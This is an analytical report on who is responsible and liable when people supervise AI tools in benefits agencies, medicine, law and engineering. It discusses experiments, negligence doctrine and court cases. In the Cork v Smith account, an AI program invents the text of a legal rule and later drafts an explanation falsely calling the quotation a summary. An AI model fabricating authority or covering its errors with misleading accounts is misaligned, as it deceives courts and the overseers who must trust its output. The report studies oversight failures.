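Ruth may feel guilty even if she has done nothing wrong, and her employer can influence that feeling through the design of her screen. Faas and colleagues tested a similar effect in the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*. They recruited people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

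The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three, simulated AI support greyed out some actions, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the support always left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

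Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six actions, and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. The group with one action also made better decisions in the first nine situations, while the other three did about equally well. Support therefore improved decisions only when it left the supervisor nothing to choose, and the researchers ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a case.

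Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Participants in all groups held the AI about as responsible as its developer, even though an AI system can't be blameworthy.

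The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. In the last situation no action could save the drone, yet people with six options felt more responsible than people with one. This was reasonable, because their choices had mattered in the earlier rounds and they didn't know that the last crash was unavoidable. But it means that a designer could make a nominal supervisor feel responsible by adding a second button that changes nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants faced no real consequences and were not trained supervisors, so an experienced caseworker might react differently.

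### Answering for a decision without being to blame

Ruth's guilt may also reflect a real obligation. If the father asks why she approved the suspension, "it wasn't my fault" is true but a poor answer. He can reasonably expect her to tell him what she checked, what she could see and what she will do to help put things right. A person can be answerable in this way without deserving blame.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop the idea for people who deploy AI agents. In their example, a research leader lets an agent handle her correspondence, and it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She didn't control or foresee that message, but they argue that she must answer for it, regardless of fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The question for her is whether she gave the agent adequate rules for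 her role and reviewed how it applied them.

This account fits the benefits agency much better than it fits Ruth, who chose neither the tool nor the panel. Baum and colleagues say that whoever deploys a system has a separate duty to assign a competent overseer, and that the provider must make the system possible to oversee. They say that rules and logs kept only for show don't count as oversight, and that an organisation should postpone using a system if real oversight is impossible. An agency that can't give Ruth a working check would therefore be at fault for using the tool, even before anyone loses a payment.

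Ruth could give the father a short, useful answer: "I had 72 seconds, and the panel showed me only the tool's data." He would then know where to direct his complaint. But people may treat her explanation as a confession. A supervisor who expects this will say as little as possible, which benefits the people who set her workload.

### Designers, managers and meaningful human control

Knowing what control over an automated system requires helps identify who else is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They reject the assumption that having a person "in the loop" is enough.

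The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. One image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A benefits tool that matches people by name has a similar defect. It may usually be right, but it responds to the wrong fact when two people share a name.

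The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others can legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Being *in a position* to understand these things is enough, so a manager can't avoid responsibility by never asking how often the tool is wrong.

Ruth doesn't meet this condition, because nobody gave her the means to understand the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a reviewer who approves 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, and treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. The agency's manager could meet the condition. He chose the tool, set the caseload and could have asked for a test with seeded errors. After Daniel's email, he knew the panel was useless.

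Sometimes nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with an AI scribe if the maker's engineers know that it often omits symptoms mentioned in passing and expect doctors to notice, while the doctors think it records everything. This responsibility gap arises because the engineers' knowledge doesn't reach the doctors, not because the machine learns unpredictably. The maker could close it by telling the doctors about the omissions and making sure they understood.

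If we look beyond the supervisor, we may also find too many responsible people. The engineer, the buyer and the manager may each have done something wrong, and each can point to the other two. Baum and colleagues consider this problem easier to solve than a gap in responsibility. I agree, partly because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. If the manager ignored Daniel's warning, that adds to the manager's blame without reducing Clare's for staying silent.

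## The liability of the supervising professional

Several people can be fully to blame for the same harm, but the person who suffered it can recover the loss only once. A court therefore has to work out what each of them did wrong and what effect it had. To win a negligence claim against a supervisor, the injured person must prove that the supervisor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. The employer often pays, but a finding of negligence can still damage the supervisor's career.

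A professional's duty of care to the person she serves is rarely disputed. A doctor who approves a scribe's note owes the patient that duty, whether a person or software drafted it. A solicitor owes a duty to her client, but generally not to the opponent, who may waste days looking for a court case that an AI tool made up. Ruth may owe no duty to the father whose payments she stopped, because English courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for money lost through an official's mistake in running a benefits scheme. He would probably have to appeal or complain instead.

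### One careless approval or an impossible caseload

The doctor who approved "no known allergies" for a patient with a penicillin allergy has almost certainly breached her duty if she had time to read the note. Showing that her colleagues also approve notes unread would not help her much. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, but in *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords added that their practice must withstand logical analysis. Approving unread notes from a tool known to make mistakes is hard to defend logically.

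Supervision can also shift fault from the junior to the supervisor, as in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. He asked a senior registrar to check his work, but the registrar missed the mistake on the X-ray and later repeated it. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the registrar had been negligent but the junior had not, because he had asked for the check. A doctor who checks a scribe's draft is in the registrar's position.

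Suppose the doctor has 72 seconds for each note, as Ruth had for each file. A court that looks only at the allergy note will ask what a reasonable doctor in her post would have done with it. She can answer that nobody could have read every note and that she had no reason to pick this one. But that raises the question of why she kept signing notes she knew she couldn't check.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) updated *Effective supervision*, its guidance for English solicitors, on 12 June 2026, after a Court of Appeal ruling on what work solicitors may delegate (SRA, 2026). The guidance includes fictional case studies. In one, a firm gives high-risk work to junior staff and checks only a small sample because there is too much to read. In another, a solicitor with her own cases looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months. The SRA would not accept either arrangement as effective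 supervision. It also expects solicitors to judge whether they can exercise real control before they act as supervisors, so accepting the role without that control can itself be a professional failing.

These examples are about supervising people. The guidance has only two paragraphs on AI, which require appropriate human review of AI-assisted work and an authorised individual to keep ultimate responsibility, but give no caseload. Under the guidance, the firm, rather than the solicitor, should also pay for enough supervision. The guidance does not bind a court, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a reasonable solicitor does.

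Courts applying American negligence law may examine the employer's conduct instead of the individual's. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), the personal injury lawyer Rick Wagner imagines a health insurer whose adjusters have high caseloads and must justify in writing any departure from an AI risk score. A claimant's treatment is delayed and her condition worsens. Wagner thinks the court should examine how the insurer arranged the work, not what each adjuster intended. He relies partly on litigation over Colossus, a program from the 1990s that recommended settlements for injury claims. Insurers called it advisory, but it often anchored adjusters' offers.

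This seems right for an adjuster who can't change her targets, but less so for a senior doctor who helped to set them. If the supervisor could have checked the file, the fault naturally lies in the single approval. If she couldn't, she is at fault only if she knew that and had a realistic way to refuse, reduce or report the caseload. An adjuster who reported it and got no answer has a good defence, particularly if she kept a copy of her report.

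Htin analyses breach with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking a note takes six minutes of a doctor's time, worth £6. Suppose also that 2% of notes are wrong, 1% of wrong notes injure somebody and the average injury costs £100,000. Each unchecked note then carries an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.01 × £100,000 = £20. Checking removes only part of this risk, so B should be compared with the loss that the check prevents. A check that catches 40% of errors prevents £8 of loss, which is more than its £6 cost. If it catches 20%, it prevents only £4, and a doctor who skips it has not been negligent by this measure.

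English judges weigh similar factors but rarely calculate the result. The formula is still useful because it shows that a duty to review depends on whether review works. Htin takes the extreme case of a tool that finds tumours in patterns no human eye can see. The burden of verifying its output is practically infinite, so the doctor is arguably not negligent for failing to verify it. Promising patients that a doctor would verify the output is harder to justify.

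### Using a tool beyond its intended purpose

A stroke doctor who sends a patient home because the triage software raised no alert has relied on it for something its maker never claimed it could do. This counts against her but isn't decisive, because doctors may lawfully use many drugs and devices outside their approved purposes, and sometimes have good reason to. A court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on the software in this way. The maker's instructions are strong evidence that a reasonable doctor would not, and the FDA's 2022 letter makes it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

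The supervising professional's position is better if the tool's role grew without her knowledge. If an update adds suggested diagnoses to an AI scribe and the sales material encourages doctors to use them, a doctor can reasonably say she used the product as the maker presented it. She would still need a reason for trusting a diagnosis she could have checked.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to use high-risk systems according to their instructions. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Silva Urdaneta reads Articles 14 and 26 as potentially relevant to the civil standard of care, but does not treat a breach of them as enough to establish liability. On this reading, a Spanish or French court could use the instructions to decide what counts as careful use, but the patient would still have to prove that careless use harmed her.

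### A 40% chance of catching the error

Causation depends on what would have happened if the supervisor had done her job. In the allergy case, a proper check would almost certainly have caught the error, because the correct information was available from the patient and probably in her old record. Causation is harder to establish when the omitted detail is a chest pain that the patient mentioned once in a long consultation. Suppose that a proper review would have caught this omission 40% of the time, catching it would have prevented the harm, and the harm amounts to 100,000.

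Under a more-likely-than-not rule, the patient must show that proper review would probably have prevented the harm. The chance that it would have was only 40%, so she gets nothing. Under a loss-of-chance rule, her loss is that 40% chance, so she gets 40% of 100,000, or 40,000.

| Chance that proper review would have prevented the harm | More-likely-than-not rule | Loss-of-chance rule |
|---|---|---|
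| 20% | 0 | 20,000 |
| 40% | 0 | 40,000 |
| 60% | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |

Patients receive less under the loss-of-chance rule when the chance is above half, but the rule matches payments to the harm that careless supervision causes. Among 100 patients in the 40% row, skipped reviews cause about 4 million of loss, and supervisors pay none of it under the first rule. In the 60% row, skipped reviews cause 6 million of loss and supervisors pay 10 million. The first rule therefore protects patients least where errors are hard to spot, which is where supervisors are most tempted to give up.

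The first rule also makes the award depend heavily on how accurately the chance can be measured. In the earlier example, doctors caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. If they had caught 24, or 48%, the award would fall from 100,000 to nothing under the first rule and from 60,000 to 48,000 under the second. Random variation could easily produce that difference of six errors. A test average is also only a starting point, because the court has to decide about one particular error, which may have been much easier or harder to see than most.

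Catching an error doesn't always prevent the harm. If review would have caught the chest pain 70% of the time, and earlier treatment would then have worked 60% of the time, the chance that review would have prevented the harm is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

England uses the more-likely-than-not rule for physical injury. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital missed his hip injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing for losing that chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly dismissed a lump as harmless, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The judges rejected his claim by three votes to two, and the decision remains the law.

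*Wilsher* shows that a patient who proves that a supervisor was careless can still lose on causation. Too much oxygen was only one of five possible causes of the baby's blindness. In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a new trial because nobody had proved that the oxygen caused the blindness.

English law compensates some lost chances of financial gain, mainly if the result depended on what a third party would have done. If a solicitor's carelessness prevents her client from pursuing a lawsuit that had a 40% chance of success, the client can recover roughly 40% of its value. This rule doesn't clearly help the client if the uncertainty is about whether the solicitor herself would have noticed an error, because she isn't a third party. That uncertainty hardly arises with invented citations, since anyone who looks up a nonexistent case will fail to find it.

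French courts compensate a lost chance, or *perte de chance*, in claims against both doctors and lawyers. The chance must have been real, and the award must be less than the full loss. Spanish courts have a similar doctrine, *pérdida de oportunidad*, which they use in claims against lawyers and often in medical cases, particularly against public hospitals. A patient in either country could hope for close to 40,000 where an English patient would get nothing. Silva Urdaneta presents loss of chance as available only where appropriate, and adds that French and Spanish rules on evidence and employers can lead to materially different results. American states are divided on the doctrine in medical cases.

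Unlike a negligence claim, professional discipline doesn't require a loss. The SRA says it may act on a serious failure of supervision even if no client suffered direct harm.

### Lawyers who signed for someone else's research

Far more decisions about supervising AI concern lawyers than any other profession, because a judge can look up a citation and discover that it is false. The journalist Joanna Goodman reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 cases involving AI hallucinations on 9 June 2026, including 59 in the UK. Many such cases involve people without a lawyer, and the database doesn't record filings in which a supervisor caught the mistake. The total therefore shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often supervision fails.

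In the English case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the judge, Mullen (2026), was handling a routine request to transfer an insolvency practitioner's files to someone else. He asked the large law firm Pinsent Masons what power he had to grant one part of the request. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting, and the program invented the text of a rule that gave the court exactly this power. The answer recommended checking the wording on the government's legislation website, and later answers repeated the recommendation.

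As far as the evidence shows, the junior did not check the text before sending it to a senior associate, and did not mention AI. The associate had once looked for such a power herself without finding one, and she assumed that her colleague had found it. A draft letter went to her and to the partner shortly after noon on 30 March 2026. The partner took the quotation at face value and replied at 1.10pm that the letter was "good to go". At 2pm the associate wrote that she was checking the letter, and at 2.10pm she approved it. She later explained that she had given it only a cursory look because the partner had already checked it.

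Two experienced lawyers had therefore reviewed the letter without looking up the rule. The judge looked it up and asked for an explanation. The junior used the same program to draft one, which claimed that the false quotation had only been a summary. The associate approved this letter too, although the explanation made little sense and part of it confused her. Mullen could not accept it and ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in sworn statements.

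The judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the associate. He did not name the junior, but he called the junior's conduct "very troubling" and asked the SRA to investigate whether the junior had honestly believed the letters. He also considered contempt proceedings, but thought them disproportionate. He accepted that the two supervisors had not meant to mislead him, and negligence alone is not enough for contempt. But he said supervisors remain accountable for the work of the people they supervise. He made no final findings, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and the junior had given no statement.

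The client's loss was small and the firm agreed to pay the extra costs, so the case would have been a poor one to sue over. The supervisors were exposed to discipline long before anyone had a claim worth bringing. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* predicts that professional negligence claims will inevitably rise after the case. That may happen, though barristers who handle such claims have an interest in predicting it.

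In a prominent English case that followed a different pattern, a barrister in the last stage of her training signed a court document that relied on five cases that did not exist. Mr Justice Ritchie (2025) heard the case, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, in April. He ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the costs their conduct had wasted, and referred both to their regulators. In June, two judges in the High Court decided whether the lawyers should also face contempt proceedings (*Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*, 2025).

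The judges rejected the barrister's explanation and found grounds for contempt proceedings against her, but chose not to start any. According to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of the barrister who represented the law centre, they cleared a paralegal whom Ritchie had criticised. They found no reason to suspect that her supervising solicitor had deliberately put false material before the court, but they asked the SRA to look at how he had responded to the problem and whether he had checked the barrister's competence. They also asked the barrister's regulator to investigate those responsible for supervising her training.

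The judges held that lawyers must check AI research, whether they do it themselves or rely on someone else's, just as they must check a trainee's work. In the second case, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on AI research done by his own client, who was not his employee, and had failed to check it.

The Upper Tribunal went further against supervisors in an immigration case, *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). One of the firms had filed false citations in a document that its senior solicitor said a part-time trainee had drafted, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* quotes the judge as saying that a lawyer who delegates work remains responsible for its accuracy. According to a commentary from Chambers and Partners, the tribunal considered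 that a lawyer who fails to check such work may be *more* culpable than the person who introduced the error. This makes sense if the supervisor knows the danger and the trainee doesn't, but less sense if the trainee hides the use of AI, as the junior at Pinsent Masons effectively did.

American courts have also divided the penalties differently. In February 2025 a Wyoming judge imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who had used AI to draft a filing, and removed him from the case. The judge fined two lawyers who had signed it without checking it $1,000 each. A few months later, a court-appointed official in California ordered the law firms K&L Gates and Ellis George to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations, but penalised no individual lawyer.

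| Case | Drafter | Supervisor or co-signer | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000 fine and removal from the case | $1,000 fine each | None |
| California, 2025 | No individual penalty | No individual penalty | About $31,000 between two firms |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | Costs order and referral to her regulator | Referral to the SRA | Costs order |
| *Cork v Smith*, 2026 | Unnamed, under SRA investigation | Public admonishment, under SRA investigation | Public admonishment |

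The penalties depended a good deal on who knew that AI was involved and how honestly the lawyers explained themselves. Mullen wrote that if the firm had admitted the true cause of the first letter and apologised, he might have done no more than make sure it covered the client's costs. A supervisor who approves a false quotation, and then approves an explanation for it without asking the drafter what happened, makes a second mistake that is much harder to excuse than the first.

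The outcomes of many disciplinary cases are still unknown. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to VinciWorks' *Is SRA's AI warning a wake-up call for UK law firms?*, and some investigations continue. Invented citations are also the easiest errors to prove. Goodman quotes a software executive who worries more about a contract clause that looks right but is wrong for the deal. A supervisor could approve many such clauses before one of them reached a court.

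### Doctors and mock juries

Courts have decided very few cases on whether a doctor was negligent for accepting or rejecting an AI tool's advice, although warnings about AI liability in medicine are common. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched American case law for a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, most of it conventional. Many claims settle privately, and a serious one can take years to reach judgment, so the shortage of decisions doesn't prove that few patients have been harmed.

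Until there are more cases, courts will apply the ordinary rules. An English judge will start from *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. In the United States, expert witnesses usually tell the jury what a competent doctor in that specialty would have done. If most radiologists start using AI, experts may eventually testify that a competent radiologist would have used it, and working without it could then be negligent.

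Experiments with mock jurors hint at how such cases might end. In one, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's role varied. Some participants read that the radiologist had used no AI, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

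When the doctor missed a bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found it, 50.0% if the AI had missed it too, and about 56% if there was no AI. For a missed cancer, the shares were 78.7%, 63.5% and about 65%. The doctor's defence therefore suffers considerably when the AI finds what she missed, but she gets little or no significant protection when it makes the same mistake.

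Other groups also learned the AI's error rate. When participants in the bleed case read that half of the tool's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient fell from 72.9% to roughly half. The effect was much weaker in the cancer case. Reasonable jurors should care about the false alarm rate, because a radiologist who follows every alarm from such a tool will order many unnecessary tests. The result also gives hospitals a reason to keep records of false alarms.

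A 2026 follow-up by the same researchers tested reading order. The AI had again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about 53% if she had read it first without AI and then again with it. Participants probably saw two readings as more careful, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

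This could push hospitals towards a procedure that protects doctors without helping patients. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not help participants catch the tool's errors. That was a different task, and two readings may work better for scans. But a hospital that adopts double reading because of how mock jurors responded should still measure whether the second reading finds more bleeds.

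The experiments differ greatly from a trial. Participants read a few paragraphs alone, heard no expert witnesses and did not have to agree with anyone. They knew from the start that the bleed was there, but real jurors would know that too, so hindsight could affect them in much the same way. In England, a judge almost always decides these claims without a jury.

A radiologist may conclude that agreeing with every AI alarm is legally safest, and an earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), with about 2,000 American adults, partly supports this. Participants judged a doctor more favourably for providing standard care and for accepting the AI's advice. But when the AI recommended unusual treatment, participants judged a doctor who rejected it only slightly less favourably, because she had still provided standard care. If fear of a lawsuit leads a supervisor to accept whatever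 the tool recommends, she no longer corrects its errors, which is what she is there to do.

### The engineer's seal

Engineering had rules against nominal supervision long before AI. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on plans to show that she takes professional responsibility for them. State rules generally allow her to do so only if she prepared the plans or had "responsible charge" of them, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. Sealing plans that someone else produced without her direction is called plan stamping, and a licensing board can punish it even if the building never fails.

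Under the National Society of Professional Engineers' position statement, an engineer who reviews finished drawings but had no part in developing them is not in responsible charge. Most of the supervisors in this report would fail that standard, including Cigna's medical directors if the reporting is right. A doctor who approves a scribe's note of her own consultation would do better, because she conducted the consultation and knows what happened in it.

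Missouri applied the rule after two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change to the rods that held up the walkways. The change doubled the load on a crucial connection, and the engineering firm approved the drawings although no one had calculated whether the connection would hold. The firm's president had sealed the structural plans and left the project to another engineer. Both engineers lost their Missouri licences, and in 1988 an appeals court upheld the findings against them. They argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court did not accept this excuse.

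In 2024 the society's ethics board applied the same idea to an engineer who had an AI drafting tool produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review before sealing them. The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the tool. An engineer may therefore delegate the drawing but must still make the decisions, and must follow the work closely enough to know which decisions it contains.

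Unlike a duty to check, this rule makes it wrong for an engineer to sign work she did not direct, so nobody has to prove that a better review would have caught the error. It also gives her a reason to refuse that an employer should understand, since she could lose her licence. But the rule works best when a person can take part in each design. A company that uses AI to produce 300 routine documents a day would have to employ many more professionals or stop calling the work supervised. Boards also often learn of plan stamping only after a complaint or a collapse.

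### Whether the signer is always liable

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on a European Commission website, says that a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI reads in a shift takes on legal liability without doing the work her signature represents. Its main evidence is that lawyers at the American firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed briefs citing cases that don't exist. It argues that if lawyers this careful can't catch AI errors, no human review can. But the piece doesn't show that anyone at the firm carefully checked those citations. At Pinsent Masons, two senior lawyers missed an invented rule because neither looked it up, and a judge discovered the error by reading the real rule.

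The claim that the signer is always liable is much closer to the truth in professional discipline than in negligence. A solicitor remains accountable to her regulator for work she supervises, and an engineer can lose her licence over work she has sealed. But the judges in *Ayinde* wanted an investigation of the people who had trained the barrister, none of whom had signed her document. A signature identifies a professional and usually makes her answerable for the work, but others may be answerable too.

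In a negligence claim, the patient must still prove breach and causation. Suppose a radiologist had ten seconds for each scan and had told the hospital in writing that this was unsafe. She might not be in breach. Even if she was, an English patient would recover nothing from her if a proper reading would have found the tumour only 40% of the time, while a French patient might recover €40,000. As Silva Urdaneta points out, a supervisor's lack of control does not automatically make the hospital or the maker liable, and the patient has to show what each of them controlled and how it contributed to the harm.

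## The liability of the employer and the maker

A patient who can't win a claim against the supervisor may still have one against the supervisor's employer or the tool's maker. Both usually have more money than the supervisor, and both had more say than she did over how she worked. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong or for a breach of its own duties, and a maker is liable for a defective product or its own carelessness.

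### The hospital's liability for people and for tools

Vicarious liability is the simplest way to hold the employer liable. The patient must prove that the doctor was negligent when she approved "no known allergies", but doesn't need to find out how the managers ran the clinic.

The clinic isn't liable in this way for the scribe's own mistakes, because software is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), confirms this.

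This rule can help an employer that overloads its staff. If a court accepts that the doctor could not have checked the note in 72 seconds and had no realistic way to refuse the work, she was not negligent, so the clinic is not vicariously liable.

According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce expects professionals to use AI with reasonable skill and care, a standard it calls "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A professional who doesn't understand a tool will find it hard to show that she used it carefully. She may also be negligent if she chooses an unsuitable model, doesn't investigate it or doesn't test its output. A radiologist could also be negligent for *not* using a tool that is good at finding tumours. But an employed radiologist rarely chooses the software, so several of these failings are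 the hospital's.

English law also has non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when it gives the work to someone else. Examples include a hospital's duty to its patients and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Under the taskforce's analysis, an NHS trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defective tool. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool.

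That would protect a patient whose doctor did nothing wrong, but it isn't clear how far the duty goes. Clyde & Co also predict that if a clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output, the defendant will argue that there was no breach and the claim fails. Courts have mostly used non-delegable duties to hold organisations liable for careless contractors, and an AI error may happen without anyone being careless. The statement doesn't bind the courts, although a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential.

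### Workloads, targets and training

An employer can also be negligent in how it organises the work. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, the second of two twins was born 68 minutes after the first because no sufficiently senior doctor came in time, and the child suffered severe brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable because either its system for summoning a doctor was inadequate or somebody had operated it badly, and the authority was at fault either way.

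A patient could make a similar argument about the supervisor who gets 300 notes a day but has time to check only 60. An employer that disputes these figures is in a weak position if it never timed a check itself. The employer can also argue that its budget is limited, and English judges are reluctant to tell public hospitals how to spend their money. This defence is less persuasive if the hospital bought the tool to save time and then used all the saved time to see more patients.

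Performance targets can discourage proper review even when the caseload is reasonable. A reviewer with six minutes for each case may still approve everything if each disagreement with the tool counts against her in her appraisal. The best evidence of this pressure will often be in appraisal forms and bonus schemes.

Clyde & Co recommend training users before a tool goes into service. This is sensible, but the Pakistani trial found that faulty advice could mislead physicians even after 20 hours of instruction. A training certificate is therefore a poor defence for a hospital if its own seeded-error test showed that its doctors miss 40% of errors. A hospital might avoid running such a test for fear that a claimant would use the result against it, but a court could treat the failure to measure an obvious risk as careless.

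The patient must still prove causation. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why the "material contribution" approach could not apply to AI. It allows a claimant to succeed when several parties' breaches contributed to one injury, though no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. That might help if a faulty draft, an excessive caseload and a hurried check all contributed, but not if nobody can show that the caseload contributed at all.

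### naviHealth and the 1% target

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns this kind of pressure. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health cover, mainly to older people. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020 for over $1 billion.

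A naviHealth tool called nH Predict uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and where they will go next. The health news site STAT reported that the company pressured employees to keep almost exactly to the predicted stays, and that they could lose their jobs if they didn't. According to *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' description of the investigation, the company's overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Long and short stays could balance out under this target, but an employee who already had several long ones would have a reason to end the next one early.

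The companies told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve cover but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. The company says these physicians review each case individually and don't rely on nH Predict when they deny cover.

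Even on this account, the tool has some influence on when a patient's discharge is considered. Coordinators use it to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility, though the company says they make the final choice by clinical judgement. A prediction of a short stay can therefore lead to an early review, even if the physician then decides independently whether the patient should leave.

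The lawsuit began in November 2023. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a patient who died in July 2023. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the companies admit that his medical records show a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage. They deny most of the other allegations.

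*Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the company knew the model had a "90% error rate". In their complaint, they base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and estimate that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 100,000 denials led to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, we would still know almost nothing about the other 99,800 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some may be too ill to do so.

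In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court still has to decide whether the company kept that promise. It will not decide whether the patients needed longer stays, or whether a 1% target is a negligent way to run a review department.

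The plaintiffs' theory of damages also concerns the contract. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* argues that the use of nH Predict caused the class to overpay for insurance. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from questioning prices filed with a regulator. The court allowed the amendment on 1 September.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence that would show how free the reviewers were to disagree with the tool. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the order includes performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors, and all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict. UnitedHealth had called the pay and disciplinary records irrelevant, but a pay scheme that rewarded short stays would be good evidence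 that reviewers could not realistically disagree with the tool.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), extended an expert deadline in September and asked the parties to propose further changes. The named defendants are all companies. naviHealth both made the tool and employed the reviewers, so it can't easily blame the maker or the employer.

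### Defects, warnings and foreseeable misuse

Most makers sell their tools to somebody else. In English law, an injured patient who has no contract with the maker will usually have to prove negligence. According to Whittaker's summary, the taskforce thinks the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually would not be liable if someone used it in an unforeseeable way. The maker of a scribe is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose language model the scribe runs on.

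Strict product liability for software in Britain depends on how the software reaches the user. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI built into a physical product but probably not pure software. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with embedded AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a clinician consults may not. The Law Commission plans to review the Act, and Clyde & Co expect a consultation later in 2026.

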